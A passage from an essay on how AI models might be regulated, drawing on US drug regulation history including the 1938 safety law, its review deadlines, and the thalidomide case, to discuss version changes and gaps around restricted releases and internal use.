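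Regulators would need to avoid repeating a full review for every new version of a model. Drug regulators similarly require a manufacturer to get permission for a major change in how it makes an approved medicine, but only to report a minor one. An AI regulator could review one model in depth before approving it, then require quick tests of later versions and another full review if their abilities grew substantially. Someone would have to decide what counts as substantial, and a small amount of extra training can sometimes have a large effect.

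The eight-year process for new drugs in the United States began as a much shorter one. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. The Food and Drug Administration had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. A deadline like this would suit AI releases much better than a process as long as today's drug trials, but it would favour the company whenever the regulator was short of staff.

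In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence for the sedative thalidomide inadequate. She repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more, which restarted the review period each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. The manufacturer had pressed her to approve the drug but could not put it on general sale without her agreement. However, it had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, which the law allowed before approval, and some of their patients had babies with the same defects. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials as well as sales. Requiring approval only for the general release of AI models would leave a similar gap for restricted releases and internal use.
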